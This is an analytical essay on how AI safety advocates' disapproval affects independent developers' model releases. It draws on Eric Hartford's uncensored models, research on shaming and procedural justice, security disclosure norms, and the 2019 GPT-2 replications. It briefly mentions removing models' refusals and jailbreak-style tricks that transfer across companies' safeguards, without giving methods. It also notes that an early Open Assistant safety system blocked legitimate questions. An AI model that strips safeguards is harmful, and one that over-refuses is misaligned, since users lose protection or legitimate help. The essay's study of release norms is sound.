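The first complaint came after the model went online and no later than 8 May, judging by the numbering of discussions on the model's page. Hugging Face lists a report of "Legal issue(s)" as number 4, and Delcos (2023) praised Hartford in number 6, *You're doing gods work son*, on 8 May. Another user opened a discussion headed "THIS MODEL IS UNETHICAL" on the page of the larger version, which must also have been public by then.

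*LLM Finetuning*, a collection of links, includes the title of an r/LocalLLaMA post that accused a Hugging Face user of threatening and harassing Hartford. The user allegedly wanted Microsoft to fire Hartford and Hugging Face to remove his model. This is one side's accusation, and it conflicts with Thompson's report that Microsoft had already laid him off. But the title describes Hartford as the creator of a model that was already out, so any such harassment also followed the release.

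All the known hostility therefore came after Hartford's first release and can't have caused it. It could have encouraged his later releases, since he was still working on the larger version after the first complaint. But a larger version was an obvious next step for someone whose first model had attracted praise and questions about how he made it.

The hostility probably affected how Hartford wrote about his critics. He told readers who opposed all uncensored models that they were not very interesting people and should leave. Two days later, in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, he explained that he had asked GPT-4 for objections because it would be more civil than his human opponents. Its objections included that extremists might use such models and that AI affects society in ways a toaster doesn't. Hartford found some validity on both sides but called his own argument "stronger and,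 of course, correct". Later that year he sounded more moderate. "I do not oppose alignment," he told 404 Media, adding that the organisations offering a chatbot should decide what it refuses.

He also made at least one change that a user requested. On 11 May, Ezi (2023) proposed in *update license* to correct the licence label on the first model's page, without commenting on the model's ethics. The page now has the new label. The change required almost nothing of Hartford, so it is weak evidence that polite requests work.

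Hartford's frustration with ChatGPT complicates the third view, because it began before he released anything. His remark that he doesn't want his own computer "arguing with me" closely fits the textbook description of reactance. But he was reacting to a restriction on every user, not to anything safety researchers had said to him. If safety staff at AI companies wanted fewer people to make uncensored models, they might achieve more by letting their products help with violent fiction than by being nicer to Hartford.

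### Attention, money and enjoyment

Self-interest could also explain many releases. Hartford's posts include donation links, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the computing behind Dolphin. In January 2026 Hartford thanked a company that was sponsoring his work with access to its chips and recommended its services to his readers. His models also gave him a reputation he could use for other projects. When he announced a new programming language that May, he introduced himself as the creator of Dolphin and Samantha, another of his models.

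Other developers can benefit from the same models. In *Wizard Vicuna 7B Uncensored*, TheBloke offers a repackaged copy of one of Hartford's models and asks users to contribute through Patreon, a site for regular donations. There is plenty of demand for altered models, so a developer doesn't need a grievance to supply them. NPR reported that several people on X said they had used such models to generate pornography, which most commercial chatbots would have refused to do.

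Many people build models because they enjoy it. In the Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI*, Connor Leahy says EleutherAI began as a hobby project during the pandemic. Hartford listed "the lulz" (laughs) among his reasons for making uncensored models. Phang and colleagues report that EleutherAI's volunteers sometimes drifted away from projects that had excited them at first, or delivered their work late. The volunteers also worried that others would publish the group's ideas without giving credit, and sometimes cited their own tweets to correct the record. These developers care about access to AI, and they also like interesting problems and recognition.

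Developers with such motives are not necessarily selfish or reckless, but they respond to different incentives. A hobbyist might hold back a model if somebody offered a more interesting problem, while a developer who wants customers will pay attention to what they ask for. Neither has much reason to change plans because a safety researcher was polite.

### Telling principle from reaction

If developers act for their own reasons, their releases should come after opportunities, such as a new model to build on, a cheaper chip or the free computing that helped people copy GPT-2 in 2019. If gatekeeping provokes them, their releases should come after refusals and public condemnation. Hartford's first release fits the first pattern. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, he had a new graphics card by March, and he had released his first uncensored model by early May.

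This evidence is weaker than it looks, because even a spiteful developer can't publish a model they are unable to build. A better test would compare developers who had the same opportunity but whom the safety community treated differently. For example, researchers might compare 100 developers who were courteously asked to hold back a model with 100 similar developers who were publicly scolded. If 30 in each group went ahead, the treatment made no difference. If 30 of the first group and 45 of the second did, the scolding caused about 15 releases, and about 30 of the scolded developers would have released even after a courteous request. With groups of this size, a gap of 15 would be only just statistically significant, so the study could easily miss a smaller effect. The researchers would also need a group whom nobody had contacted, to learn whether courtesy prevented any releases.

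Without such a study, the best evidence that developers act on principle is a view they held before the quarrel began. Howard held such a view, and so did EleutherAI's founders, who stated their purpose at the outset. The evidence for Hartford is weaker. He was new to machine learning in March 2023, and he published his four reasons only after his first release and the first complaint, so they may partly be a defence he worked out afterwards. The dates rule out hostility as the cause of his first release, but don't establish that he acted on principle.

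People can also object to limits that their own colleagues propose. Open Assistant was a chatbot that 13,500 volunteers helped build in five months. Thompson reports that when some of its leaders pushed for moderation, other volunteers questioned whether the chatbot should have any limits at all. One wrote that it should repeat a racial slur a thousand times if told to. The leaders also found an early version of their safety system too cautious, because it blocked answers to legitimate questions. Some of this disagreement would have arisen no matter how outsiders behaved.

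The first and third positions can both be partly true, because principled objection fits what Valerie Braithwaite calls resistance. Like her resistant nursing-home directors, Biderman and Howard share the gatekeepers' broad aim, safe AI, but object to leaving decisions about it to a few companies or a licensing board. A developer's principles may determine whether she opposes a request, while how people treat her affects whether she keeps talking to them or agrees to a delay. Objections persuaded Leahy not to release his copy of GPT-2, but a year later he set out to publish a copy of the much larger GPT-3.

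## Whether disapproval deters or hardens people

Connor Leahy dropped his plan to release a copy of GPT-2 after people objected, while criticism seems mostly to have made Eric Hartford ruder. Two cases can't show which reaction is usual. Researchers have much better evidence on nursing homes, tax offenders, violent men and motorists, whose behavior they measured after an authority disapproved of them. All of these groups faced inspectors or police officers they could not easily avoid, so the results need some adjustment before they apply to independent developers.

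### Respectful and stigmatising disapproval

In *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989), John Braithwaite argued that the effect of disapproval depends on how people express it. He called all social disapproval "shaming" and distinguished two forms. In reintegrative shaming, people condemn the act but treat the person with respect, avoid labels and eventually forgive. In stigmatising shaming, they condemn the person and attach a label such as "thief", with no agreed end to the disapproval. He predicted that people would offend less after reintegrative shaming and more after stigmatising shaming.

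Toni Makkai and Braithwaite tested this on Australian nursing homes in *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994). They asked inspection teams how they dealt with homes that broke the rules, and compared each home's compliance at two successive inspections. Compliance improved significantly in homes whose inspectors believed in disapproving firmly but respectfully. It fell by about the same amount where inspectors had a stigmatising attitude. The results for homes with tolerant, understanding inspectors were between these two, and their compliance also fell, according to a later summary in Murphy and Harris's *Shaming, Shame and Recidivism* (2007).

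The result for tolerance counts against the view that the safety community should simply stop criticising developers. But nobody assigned inspectors to homes at random. Comparing each home with its own past removes differences that stay constant, such as the home's size, but it doesn't rule out that a home already in decline made its inspectors harsher. The researchers also measured inspectors' beliefs, which may differ from how they behaved during inspections.

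Kristina Murphy, who has long studied tax disputes, found a large group of Australian investors who felt stigmatised. In 1998 the Australian Taxation Office began a crackdown on mass-marketed investment schemes that it said were mainly meant to avoid tax. It wrote to tens of thousands of investors to tell them that they had broken the law and had two weeks to pay. The average bill was reportedly more than A$75,000. Many investors had bought the schemes on an accountant's advice and were furious at the implication that they were tax cheats. Most refused to pay. They complained to the ombudsman and set up legal fighting funds. After a parliamentary inquiry criticised the enforcement as heavy-handed, the tax office waived the penalties and interest.

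Murphy interviewed 29 of the investors for *Procedural justice and tax compliance* and found that many had defied the tax office because they thought its procedures unfair. To see whether this held more widely, Murphy and Harris analysed a survey of 652 investors, 60 per cent of those the researchers could reach. The investors answered five questions about how respectfully the tax office had treated them and four about how the experience had affected their conduct as taxpayers, such as whether they no longer declared all their income. Those who felt more respected tended to report less evasion, with a correlation of −0.21.

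Murphy and Harris then divided this link into parts. Investors who felt stigmatised were much more likely to report shame displacement, which means turning shame into anger at whoever caused it, and investors who reported this anger also reported somewhat more evasion. Multiplying the strengths of those two links (−0.45 and 0.16) gives −0.07, so anger accounts for about a third of the total. Most of the rest is a direct link of −0.13 that their measures of emotion don't explain. Admitting to shame had no direct link with evasion, although the theory predicted that it would reduce it. Investors who wanted to put matters right reported slightly less evasion.

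These effects are small. Someone who scored one standard deviation higher on respectful treatment would score about 0.15 points lower on a five-point scale of evasion, and the whole model explained only 7 per cent of the variation. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because the investors answered all the questions in one survey during the dispute. Someone who had decided to cheat might have remembered the tax office as ruder than it was. One of the four questions about conduct was whether people had become more defiant towards the tax office, which is close to asking whether they resented it.

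In *Motivating compliance behavior among offenders*, Murphy, Bradford and Jackson (2016) surveyed 359 tax offenders three times, which makes it easier to tell what came first. Offenders who felt fairly treated were more compliant later, partly because they saw the tax office as more legitimate. Their sense of social identity explained slightly more of the link than legitimacy did. Offenders who thought punishment was more likely complied slightly less. If identity matters this much, respectful treatment may do little to encourage compliance from a developer who doesn't want to belong to the safety community.

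### The people who fear disapproval

People who have been scolded may react differently from those who want to avoid a scolding. Murphy and Harris describe a 1990 survey in which Harold Grasmick and Robert Bursik asked 360 randomly chosen people whether they would feel ashamed if they cheated on their taxes, stole something minor or drove while drunk. People who expected to feel ashamed were less inclined to commit each of the three offences, especially tax cheating and drunk driving. Later researchers found much the same for corporate offences.

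Regulators use this fear. *Shaming and compliance*, a handbook chapter, describes how they publish blacklists of tax offenders and warnings about failing schools, partly to inform customers and partly to deter others. This fits Lawrence Sherman's warning that a sanction may restrain onlookers even if it hardens its target. But Grasmick and Bursik measured people's stated inclinations rather than their behavior. Also, people who would be ashamed of stealing already think it is wrong, whereas many independent developers see nothing shameful in publishing a model's weights.

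Knowing that somebody competent will check can also influence people, whether or not they expect to be punished. For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed the chief executives of 410 nursing homes and compared their answers with official compliance records. Executives who thought inspectors would detect a violation tended to run more compliant homes, though only some of the tests showed this. The researchers found no effect from either the likelihood or the severity of punishment. *The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994) followed homes over time, using inspections from 1988 to 1990, and again found partial support for the effect of detection.

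John Braithwaite's *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) cites a review of research on corporate crime. The reviewers thought that consistent inspections with a cooperative or educational element might reduce offending substantially, and that a mixture of measures would probably reduce it most. Safety researchers can't inspect a developer's computer, but they can test almost any open-weight model after its release. A developer who expects a skilled outsider to publish test results within a week has some reason to run the tests first.

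### Arrests and what suspects had to lose

Police departments in the United States have tested the effect of arrest, a much harsher form of disapproval. In the early 1980s, Minneapolis officers called to minor domestic assaults followed a random schedule for whether to arrest the suspect, counsel the couple or separate them. Police records showed new offences within six months by 14 per cent of the suspects assigned to arrest and 21 per cent of the rest. Researchers then ran similar experiments in other cities and got results that conflicted with each other.

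*The Preventive Effects of Arrest on Intimate Partner Violence* (Maxwell, Garner and Fagan, 2002) combined the individual records from five of those cities. The records covered 4,032 assaults by men on female partners, and 43 per cent of the men were randomly assigned to arrest. The researchers interviewed 3,147 of the women at least once.

| Outcome | Men not assigned to arrest | Men assigned to arrest | Estimated effect of arrest after adjustment |
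|---|---|---|---|
| The woman reported a new offence | 42.3% | 42.9% | 25% lower odds |
| Police recorded a new offence | 21.1% | 25.7% | 4% lower odds, not significant |

Arrest shows a modest benefit when men are compared within the same city, allowing for their age, criminal record and similar differences. For a man with a 42 per cent chance of reoffending, 25 per cent lower odds would reduce that chance to about 35 per cent. The unadjusted figures make arrest look useless or harmful, but they combine cities with different rates of arrest and reoffending. Milwaukee's draw assigned two-thirds of suspects to arrest, while Colorado Springs's assigned only a quarter. If men reoffend more in a city that arrests more of them, combining the cities makes arrest look worse than it is. A man's previous arrests predicted reoffending better than whether the police arrested him this time.

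This average may hide opposite effects in different groups. According to Sherman and Harris (2015), arrest consistently reduced repeat offending among suspects who had jobs, but among the unemployed it doubled reoffending in some of the experiments and had no effect in another. *The Variable Effects of Arrest on Criminal Careers* (Sherman, Schmidt and colleagues, 1992) reports the Milwaukee experiment, which compared a night in custody, a short arrest and a warning. Arrest made no difference overall, but unemployed and unmarried men offended more after it.

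Sherman's theory of defiance would predict this, since men with a job and a wife have stronger bonds to the people who disapprove of them. But the evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment usually provides, because the researchers randomised the arrests and not the jobs. Unemployed men may differ from employed men in their drinking, neighbourhoods or past dealings with the police, and any of these could explain why they reacted badly. Sherman and Harris cite the pooled analysis as confirming the difference, but its main regressions treat employment as a separate influence on reoffending and don't test whether it changed the effect of arrest.

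Comparing online criticism of someone who publishes a model to arrest for domestic violence is useful for the idea that a sanction works through what a person might lose, though both the acts and the sanctions are very different. An anonymous hobbyist has almost nothing to lose, and might get more attention from the quarrel than from the model.

### Trials of fairer treatment

Authorities can also change how they treat everyone, without first finding out who is likely to react badly. Procedural justice means making decisions fairly, which includes giving people a hearing, respect, neutral treatment and reasons. Michael Wenzel tested it on the Australian tax office's letters to small businesses that had missed a filing deadline. Each of 2,052 taxpayers received one of three letters at random. The standard letter emphasised penalties, another showed respect and consideration while noting that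 the taxpayer had not met an obligation, and the third explained the obligation and why the tax office was pursuing it. Murphy and Harris report that individuals who got either of the new letters were more likely to file than those who got the standard letter, and that the new letters drew fewer complaints.

This is better evidence than the survey of investors, because the letters were assigned at random and the tax office could see who filed. But filing a late form is a small burden for a business, whereas a developer who holds back a finished model may lose months of work.

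In the best-known trial, researchers randomly assigned 60 police breath-testing operations in Queensland to follow either normal practice or a script designed around procedural justice. Each operation stopped several hundred drivers. Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues explain in *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy* that a normal stop lasted about 20 seconds and consisted of little more than instructions on how to blow into the device. Officers with the script also talked about road deaths and, to show neutrality, told drivers they had been chosen at random. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes, calls the approach "promising" because it significantly improved drivers' opinions of the police, their views on drink-driving and their reported compliance with officers.

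All of those results came from questionnaires, so they don't show whether anyone drove drunk less often. The scripted stops were also longer. Drivers may have responded to fairness, to the information about deaths, or just to a police officer who took the time to talk to them.

Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford ran a similar trial in Scotland, described in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters* (2015). They expected the fairer stops to increase drivers' trust in the police, but in *Where did it all go wrong?* (2016) they report that the new approach significantly worsened some important aspects of drivers' views of the police. They went back to the officers involved to find out why. In a presentation, *The Scottish Community Engagement Trial*, they pointed to police culture and to how fairly officers felt their own organisation treated them. They also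 noted that the Scottish police started with fairly high public approval, which left less room for improvement, and that it is hard to separate a script from the organisation delivering it.

An officer who resents a script can presumably make it sound insulting, and a grant-maker can do the same with a template. If a funder told its staff to write warmer rejection letters but didn't give them time to read the applications properly, it might get the Scottish result.

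A later trial measured crime as well as opinion. In 2022, David Weisburd, Cody Telep and colleagues reported on 120 small, high-crime areas in Houston, Tucson and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of the officers patrolling them had a week's training in procedural justice and the others did not. Recorded crime fell by 14 per cent in the areas with trained officers, relative to the others, and residents there were less likely to think that the police harassed people or used unnecessary force. However, residents' views of the police as legitimate did not measurably differ. Only 28 officers took part, so a few unusually good or bad ones could have affected the result.

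### Whether fairness causes compliance

The hot-spots result is puzzling because crime fell without any measurable change in perceived legitimacy. In the usual theory, fair treatment makes people see an authority as legitimate, and they then obey it more willingly. Nagin and Telep had already questioned this theory on other grounds in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020). They accept that people who think the police treat them fairly also tend to obey the law, but argue that researchers have not shown that one causes the other.

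The cause could run the other way. People who obey the law have mostly pleasant dealings with the police and so find them fair, while those who are often caught may find them unfair for that reason. People who already respect the police may also interpret a curt remark more generously. In either case, perceived fairness and compliance would rise together in the survey, even though training officers to be polite would not change anyone's behaviour.

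Nagin and Telep argue mainly that people form their opinion of the police over a lifetime, from history, culture, family and neighbourhood, so one encounter can't be expected to change it much. They say this is more than a call for more randomised experiments. They add that most people already regard laws against theft and violence as legitimate, whatever they think of the police, so fair treatment can add little to that belief. They still want the police to treat people fairly, because fairness is valuable in itself. *The limits of procedural justice* takes a similar view of the evidence, and adds that tactics for gaining compliance need moral scrutiny even when they work.

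Tom Tyler, the psychologist most closely associated with the theory, replied in 2017 that experiments in other settings, together with the studies of policing, were enough to justify reform. Other researchers have tried to test the direction of causation. *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory* (Trinkner and colleagues, 2019) included an experiment with an invented police encounter in a survey that followed the same people over time. Posch reanalysed the Scottish trial, ran several further experiments with online volunteers, and concluded that procedural justice has a central causal role. Those experiments support the claim that treatment can change what people think. They are less convincing about conduct because they relied on volunteers saying whether they would cooperate.

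This objection applies differently to AI developers. Many of them consider publishing a model's weights a public service, so the safety community can't rely on a norm that people learned in childhood, as the police can with crimes that almost everybody condemns. How the community's members behave may therefore matter more than how a police officer behaves. Opinions about the safety community are also newer than most people's opinions about the police and may be easier to change. But a developer who has spent three years on a forum where "safety" means censorship will probably interpret a polite email about safety as an attempt to censor them.

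### Security researchers and legal threats

Computer-security researchers resemble independent AI developers more closely than motorists or taxpayers do. They are skilled, many work alone, and they look for flaws in other people's software. Publishing a flaw helps both the people who will fix it and those who will exploit it. For a long time, companies that wanted to keep flaws secret relied on lawyers.

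In July 2005 Cisco and the security company Internet Security Systems tried to stop Michael Lynn from giving a conference talk about a flaw in Cisco's routers. Lynn resigned from Internet Security Systems and gave the talk anyway. The companies then obtained a court order against further disclosure, but copies of his slides were already spreading online.

Three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a similar experience in 2008, when they planned a talk on weaknesses in the Boston transit system's fare cards. The transit authority sued, and a judge ordered them not to give the talk. But the conference had already handed out their slides, and the authority's own court filings made public a report the students had written for it in confidence, so the lawsuit publicised the weaknesses even though it prevented the talk. Ten days later a different judge declined to extend the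 order. A few months after that, the authority and the students announced that they would work together to improve the system, which was help the authority could have asked for at the start.

Over the same years, many companies and researchers settled on coordinated disclosure. A researcher reports a flaw privately, the company has time to fix it, and the researcher can then publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has made 90 days a familiar deadline. Companies used to call this "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who did otherwise was irresponsible. Partly for that reason, Microsoft replaced "responsible" with "coordinated" in 2010.

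Companies also began to pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Netscape offered rewards for flaws in its web browser in 1995, and Google and Microsoft started larger bug-bounty programmes in 2010 and 2013. In 2016 the US Defense Department invited outsiders to attack some of its public websites. More than 1,400 people registered, some of whom might have worried a decade earlier about being prosecuted for looking for such flaws. They found 138 flaws that qualified for a reward, and the department paid them about $75,000 in total.

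Most researchers don't seem to have made money their main condition for cooperating. A working group convened by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration published a survey in 2016 in which 92 per cent of researchers said they generally took part in some form of coordinated disclosure. Only 15 per cent expected payment, but 70 per cent expected regular communication about the flaw. Sixty per cent gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company. The respondents had volunteered for a survey about disclosure, so they were probably more cooperative than researchers in general, and the reasons they gave may not be the ones they act on.

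The law changed more slowly. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, which could cover much security testing. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the act for good-faith security research. Good-faith research means testing done to find or fix a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used primarily to make the products or their users safer. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet isn't protected. The policy also doesn't prevent a company from suing, or a state from prosecuting under its own law.

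Nobody knows how much of the cooperation came from dropping threats. Software companies were also losing more money to attacks, so they had more reason to want reports, and bounties gave researchers a legal income. Threats may also have worked better than the famous cases suggest, because researchers who received a lawyer's letter and kept quiet left no public record. Still, companies with money, lawyers and a criminal statute on their side found it worthwhile to offer researchers a fair procedure. The safety community has more reason to do the same because it can't prosecute anyone.

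### A safe harbour for people who test AI

Outside testers of AI now face some of the problems that security researchers faced. Stella Biderman told the US Senate in 2023 that companies suspended the accounts of researchers who probed their models. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies' terms of service discouraged the research needed to find out whether their models were safe. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) They asked companies to promise not to sue people who tested models in good faith and followed rules for disclosing what they found. They also asked companies not to suspend those people's accounts, with independent reviewers helping to decide who qualified. Several hundred people signed an open letter in support.

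Other researchers asked the US government for an exemption from the copyright law that restricts breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, so that they could test AI models for bias and other harmful output. The government refused in October 2024, saying the main obstacles were the companies' terms and account suspensions, which an exemption wouldn't remove. The next year, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and another group of researchers proposed standard reports for flaws in AI models, disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a centre to pass reports on to every company affected. A trick that gets past one company's safeguards often works on its competitors' models too, so telling only one company leaves the others exposed.

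These proposals protect people who test models but not those who publish them. An independent developer who releases an uncensored model isn't reporting a flaw, and would need no safe harbour to release it. But the same person may do both, because someone who knows how to remove a model's refusals also knows how its safeguards fail and could report this to the company that built them. If the company responds by closing the person's account, the remaining way to share that knowledge is a public release.

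### Developers who can leave

A nursing home needs inspectors' approval to stay in business, and a taxpayer will owe tax again next year, so both have to keep dealing with an authority even if they dislike it. This gives a respectful official another chance to influence them. A developer who dislikes how safety researchers behave can stop answering them, and further disapproval then has no influence. The researchers may not notice, because the developers who still talk to them are the ones who never minded their behavior.

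Security researchers could leave too, and some could make a lot of money by doing so. In 2015 a broker called Zerodium offered $1 million for a way to break into iPhones remotely. Apple's first bounty programme, announced the following year, paid at most $200,000. Companies could not always outbid such buyers, but they could offer public credit, a prompt reply and a date after which the researcher was free to speak. A safety researcher could offer a developer much the same. A developer can comply with an open-ended request to hold back a model only by giving up on releasing it, so the researcher could instead ask for 30 days and promise to send test results by then. This can't work quite like coordinated disclosure, where the company can fix a flaw before the researcher publishes it, because there may be no fix for what a dangerous model can do. The 30 days would be useful mainly for testing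 the model, or for warning people who could prepare for its release.

Even if respectful treatment has the full effect that Murphy and Harris's correlation suggests, it would not make gatekeeping reliable. Suppose 20 developers each have a 10 per cent chance of publishing something dangerous. If treating them much more respectfully lowered each one's inclination to publish by a fifth of a standard deviation, and inclinations were normally distributed, each one's chance would fall to about 7 per cent. The chance that at least one of them published would fall from 88 to 77 per cent. That reduction is worth the small effort of being more respectful, but a funder who thought a model was dangerous would still want another way to stop its release.

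## Four attempts to match GPT-2 in 2019

In 2019, OpenAI tried to persuade other researchers to hold back large language models, but it had no inspectors or penalties to enforce this. That year, four groups outside the company trained models about the size of its largest GPT-2, and each had to decide what to publish. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, describes their decisions using 42 interviews with AI researchers, including Connor Leahy and members of two of the other groups. The episode is the best-documented test of a release norm. Leahy's case is especially useful because he announced a plan and changed it after hearing objections.

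### Why OpenAI withheld the largest model

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published the smallest of GPT-2's four versions, which had 117 million parameters. It held back the other three, the largest of which had 1.5 billion, and released them one at a time in May, August and November. It feared that people would use the largest to produce fake news, spam and posts from fake accounts. It also called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and said researchers would eventually need norms for publishing risky work. An OpenAI employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron thought it best to start changing publication norms while the idea still seemed "like a big joke", so that researchers would be ready when it mattered.

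OpenAI had annoyed part of its audience before it asked anyone for anything. Many researchers took its warning about GPT-2 as a boast. Shevlane explains that a laboratory can hardly call its model dangerous without implying that the model is a breakthrough, and university researchers already thought company laboratories got too much credit. Some also complained that journalists had tried GPT-2 before other scientists could.

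### Leahy's copy

Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich. He had admired OpenAI, but he distrusted authority and assumed the company was withholding GPT-2 out of greed. The secrecy also attracted him. He thought it would put off established researchers, but he considered himself a "curious hacker", to whom "it was much cooler to do something scary". His response was close to reactance, and nobody at OpenAI had heard of him yet, so gatekeeping can evidently provoke developers the gatekeepers don't know.

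In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimates that he spent 200 hours on the project, mostly in a university computer lab in April and May. He had never worked with GPT-2's type of model or with Google's specialised chips. He told Shevlane that OpenAI's published code gave him about 80 per cent of what he needed.

Leahy got the chips from a Google programme that lends them to researchers. The first ones had too little memory, and he had "basically given up" when Google's staff emailed to ask what he thought of the service. He sent detailed comments and mentioned that he was trying to copy GPT-2 but would need a far bigger machine, which they then offered him. He put the value of the computing at about $43,000 and spent €600 to €800 of his own money.

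On 6 June Leahy published a long essay defending his plan to release the model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He invited anyone who disagreed to contact him, and emailed OpenAI at the same time. Most people who replied supported him.

The next day Leahy spoke by video for about an hour with Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, and two of the researchers who had built GPT-2. Clark was friendly and told him more about possible misuse than OpenAI had published, using Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea as an example. Leahy came away thinking better of OpenAI and somewhat more worried about the model, but he still intended to release it.

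He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose work he greatly admired. Shlegeris said that publishing the model would probably do little harm, but that somebody would eventually build one that could do a lot of harm, and researchers needed to be used to taking their time by then. He added that if researchers mocked or undercut every laboratory that hesitated, laboratories would learn to rush. Leahy agreed at once. He told Shevlane that he didn't want to be the "famous case" of the first person to break the norm, and on 13 June he announced that he would not release the model.

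### A weaker model than he thought

Leahy had also learned by then that his copy was poor. His *Addendum*, published the same day, gives the copy's scores on three standard tests, which he calculated with OpenAI's help. The scores are perplexities, which measure how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that gave every correct word a 1-in-20 chance would score 20.

| Test | OpenAI's largest GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
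|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted that his model wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He had let test material get into the training data, used measures whose mathematics he didn't understand, and taken his samples from a half-trained version. He thought the faults would be easy to fix. Rowan Zellers, who led a rival project, told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right and could have done much better with more data and another month.

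Leahy's model hardly worked, and this probably influenced his decision in both directions. It removed the main safety argument against a release, and he wrote in a comment under his announcement that "my failure encouraged me to dump it". He also thought that other people could save computing by starting from his version. But the failure also removed much of the glory of a release, so a sceptic could say that he gave up nothing by withholding the model. He called his decision mostly symbolic, a sign of good faith before somebody made a copy that did work.

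### The other three groups

Zellers's team, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, had announced its own model, Grover, in late May. The team trained it to write fake news so that researchers could study and learn to detect it. In the team's tests, people rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda by human writers. Zellers disagreed with OpenAI because he thought the biggest danger was keeping large models from researchers, who would then have no defence when someone malicious built one.

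Zellers nevertheless held back the largest Grover model. Other language researchers had told him that such models were dangerous, and he didn't want to "rub people the wrong way". OpenAI had not contacted the team before its first announcement, so his restraint came from expecting his colleagues to disapprove. He still sent the model to researchers who emailed him, after looking up their names on Google, and the team published all the code needed to train another. In September the team released the largest model, pointing out that similar ones were already available.

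Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, built their model by adapting Grover's code. *OpenGPT-2* mentions "multiple attempts" to ask GPT-2's developers about technical details, which got no reply. The students released a full-size model on 22 August. It mostly scored slightly worse than OpenAI's largest model and better than the second largest. They argued that if two students with no experience in language modelling could copy GPT-2, many other people could too, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text.

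The timing was awkward for OpenAI, which had published a six-month review two days earlier. In it, OpenAI said that coordination was "difficult, but possible", that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet released a full-size version. It added in a footnote that these conversations were hard to arrange because it was unclear whom to approach in each organisation. The Brown students had tried to contact OpenAI with a technical question, but they never discussed their publication plans with its policy staff.

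Salesforce, a large software company, released a slightly bigger model in September. Users could tell it what kind of text to write, including posts in the style of a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories. Its researchers discussed the ethics at length and consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and other organisations, but they did not consult OpenAI's policy team. They attached a non-binding request that people not use the model to promote violence or hatred.

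| Group | Contact | Treatment | Stated reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leahy | Emailed OpenAI when he announced his plan | Friendly call with OpenAI, then a talk with Shlegeris | Researchers should get used to caution before models become dangerous | Never released the full-size copy |
| Grover team | Talked to worried colleagues, not to OpenAI | Colleagues voiced concern | Scientists need access, but some of them think the model is dangerous | Held back the largest model until September |
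| Brown students | Emailed GPT-2's authors for technical advice | No reply | Copying is easy, and defenders need the model | Released in August |
| Salesforce | Consulted the Partnership on AI, not OpenAI | Discussion with the Partnership's staff | Other scientists can check the work, defenders benefit, and self-imposed bans don't work | Released in September |

The Brown students' argument for releasing their model didn't depend on whether OpenAI answered them, and nothing suggests that they released it because OpenAI had ignored them. They also inferred from OpenAI's August findings that their model would be little more dangerous, if at all, than the one OpenAI had just published. Still, by not answering, OpenAI missed its only known chance to make the case to them that Shlegeris had made to Leahy.

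### Google's free computing

All four groups used Google's cloud-computing service, and Google gave Leahy and the Brown students free computing. Gokaslan explained to Shevlane that this made commercial sense because programmers write the code for a large model to suit a particular kind of chip, so people who later build on that code will tend to rent the same kind. Google was competing with the chip maker NVIDIA, and for a time its own chips were by far the easiest way to train a model like GPT-2.

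The Brown students estimated that their project used about $500,000 of computing. They trained ten versions of the model, and the first was the best. Google's staff had been happy to help, and bad publicity doesn't seem to have made the company less generous. But they asked the students to release the model quietly, because Leahy's announcement had attracted too much attention and Google didn't want headlines about handing out dangerous computing power.

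This supports the view that developers act when they get an opportunity. Leahy's distrust of OpenAI would have led to nothing if Google hadn't offered him a bigger machine after he gave up. A safety researcher who wanted to prevent these copies might have done better to call the head of Google's programme than each student, though this would have worked only for a while. Gokaslan said a friend's start-up had spare Google credits, and that a patient person could have trained the model for under $10,000. In August, NVIDIA published code that let people train such models on its own chips.

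### Companies that followed OpenAI

Several companies held back models without needing to be persuaded. Hugging Face, then a small firm making a chatbot, said it would publish nothing larger than OpenAI had. One of its staff told Shevlane that publishing a larger model would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work they had borrowed, and that they expected OpenAI to publish it soon anyway. The Israeli company AI21 Labs thought the danger was exaggerated but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. NVIDIA withheld a model with 8.3 billion parameters, and Microsoft withheld one with 17 billion. Cameron attributed NVIDIA's decision to fear of bad publicity and Microsoft's to concern about the risks of generated text.

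Shevlane argues that companies are easier to influence because they have managers who can stop a publication, and lawyers and publicists who worry about scandal. University researchers have no such managers, and they need publications to advance. Leahy had even less to restrain him, since publicity was part of what he wanted. The fuss that made NVIDIA cautious made GPT-2 more exciting to him. Salesforce is an exception, since it had managers and publicists but released its model anyway.

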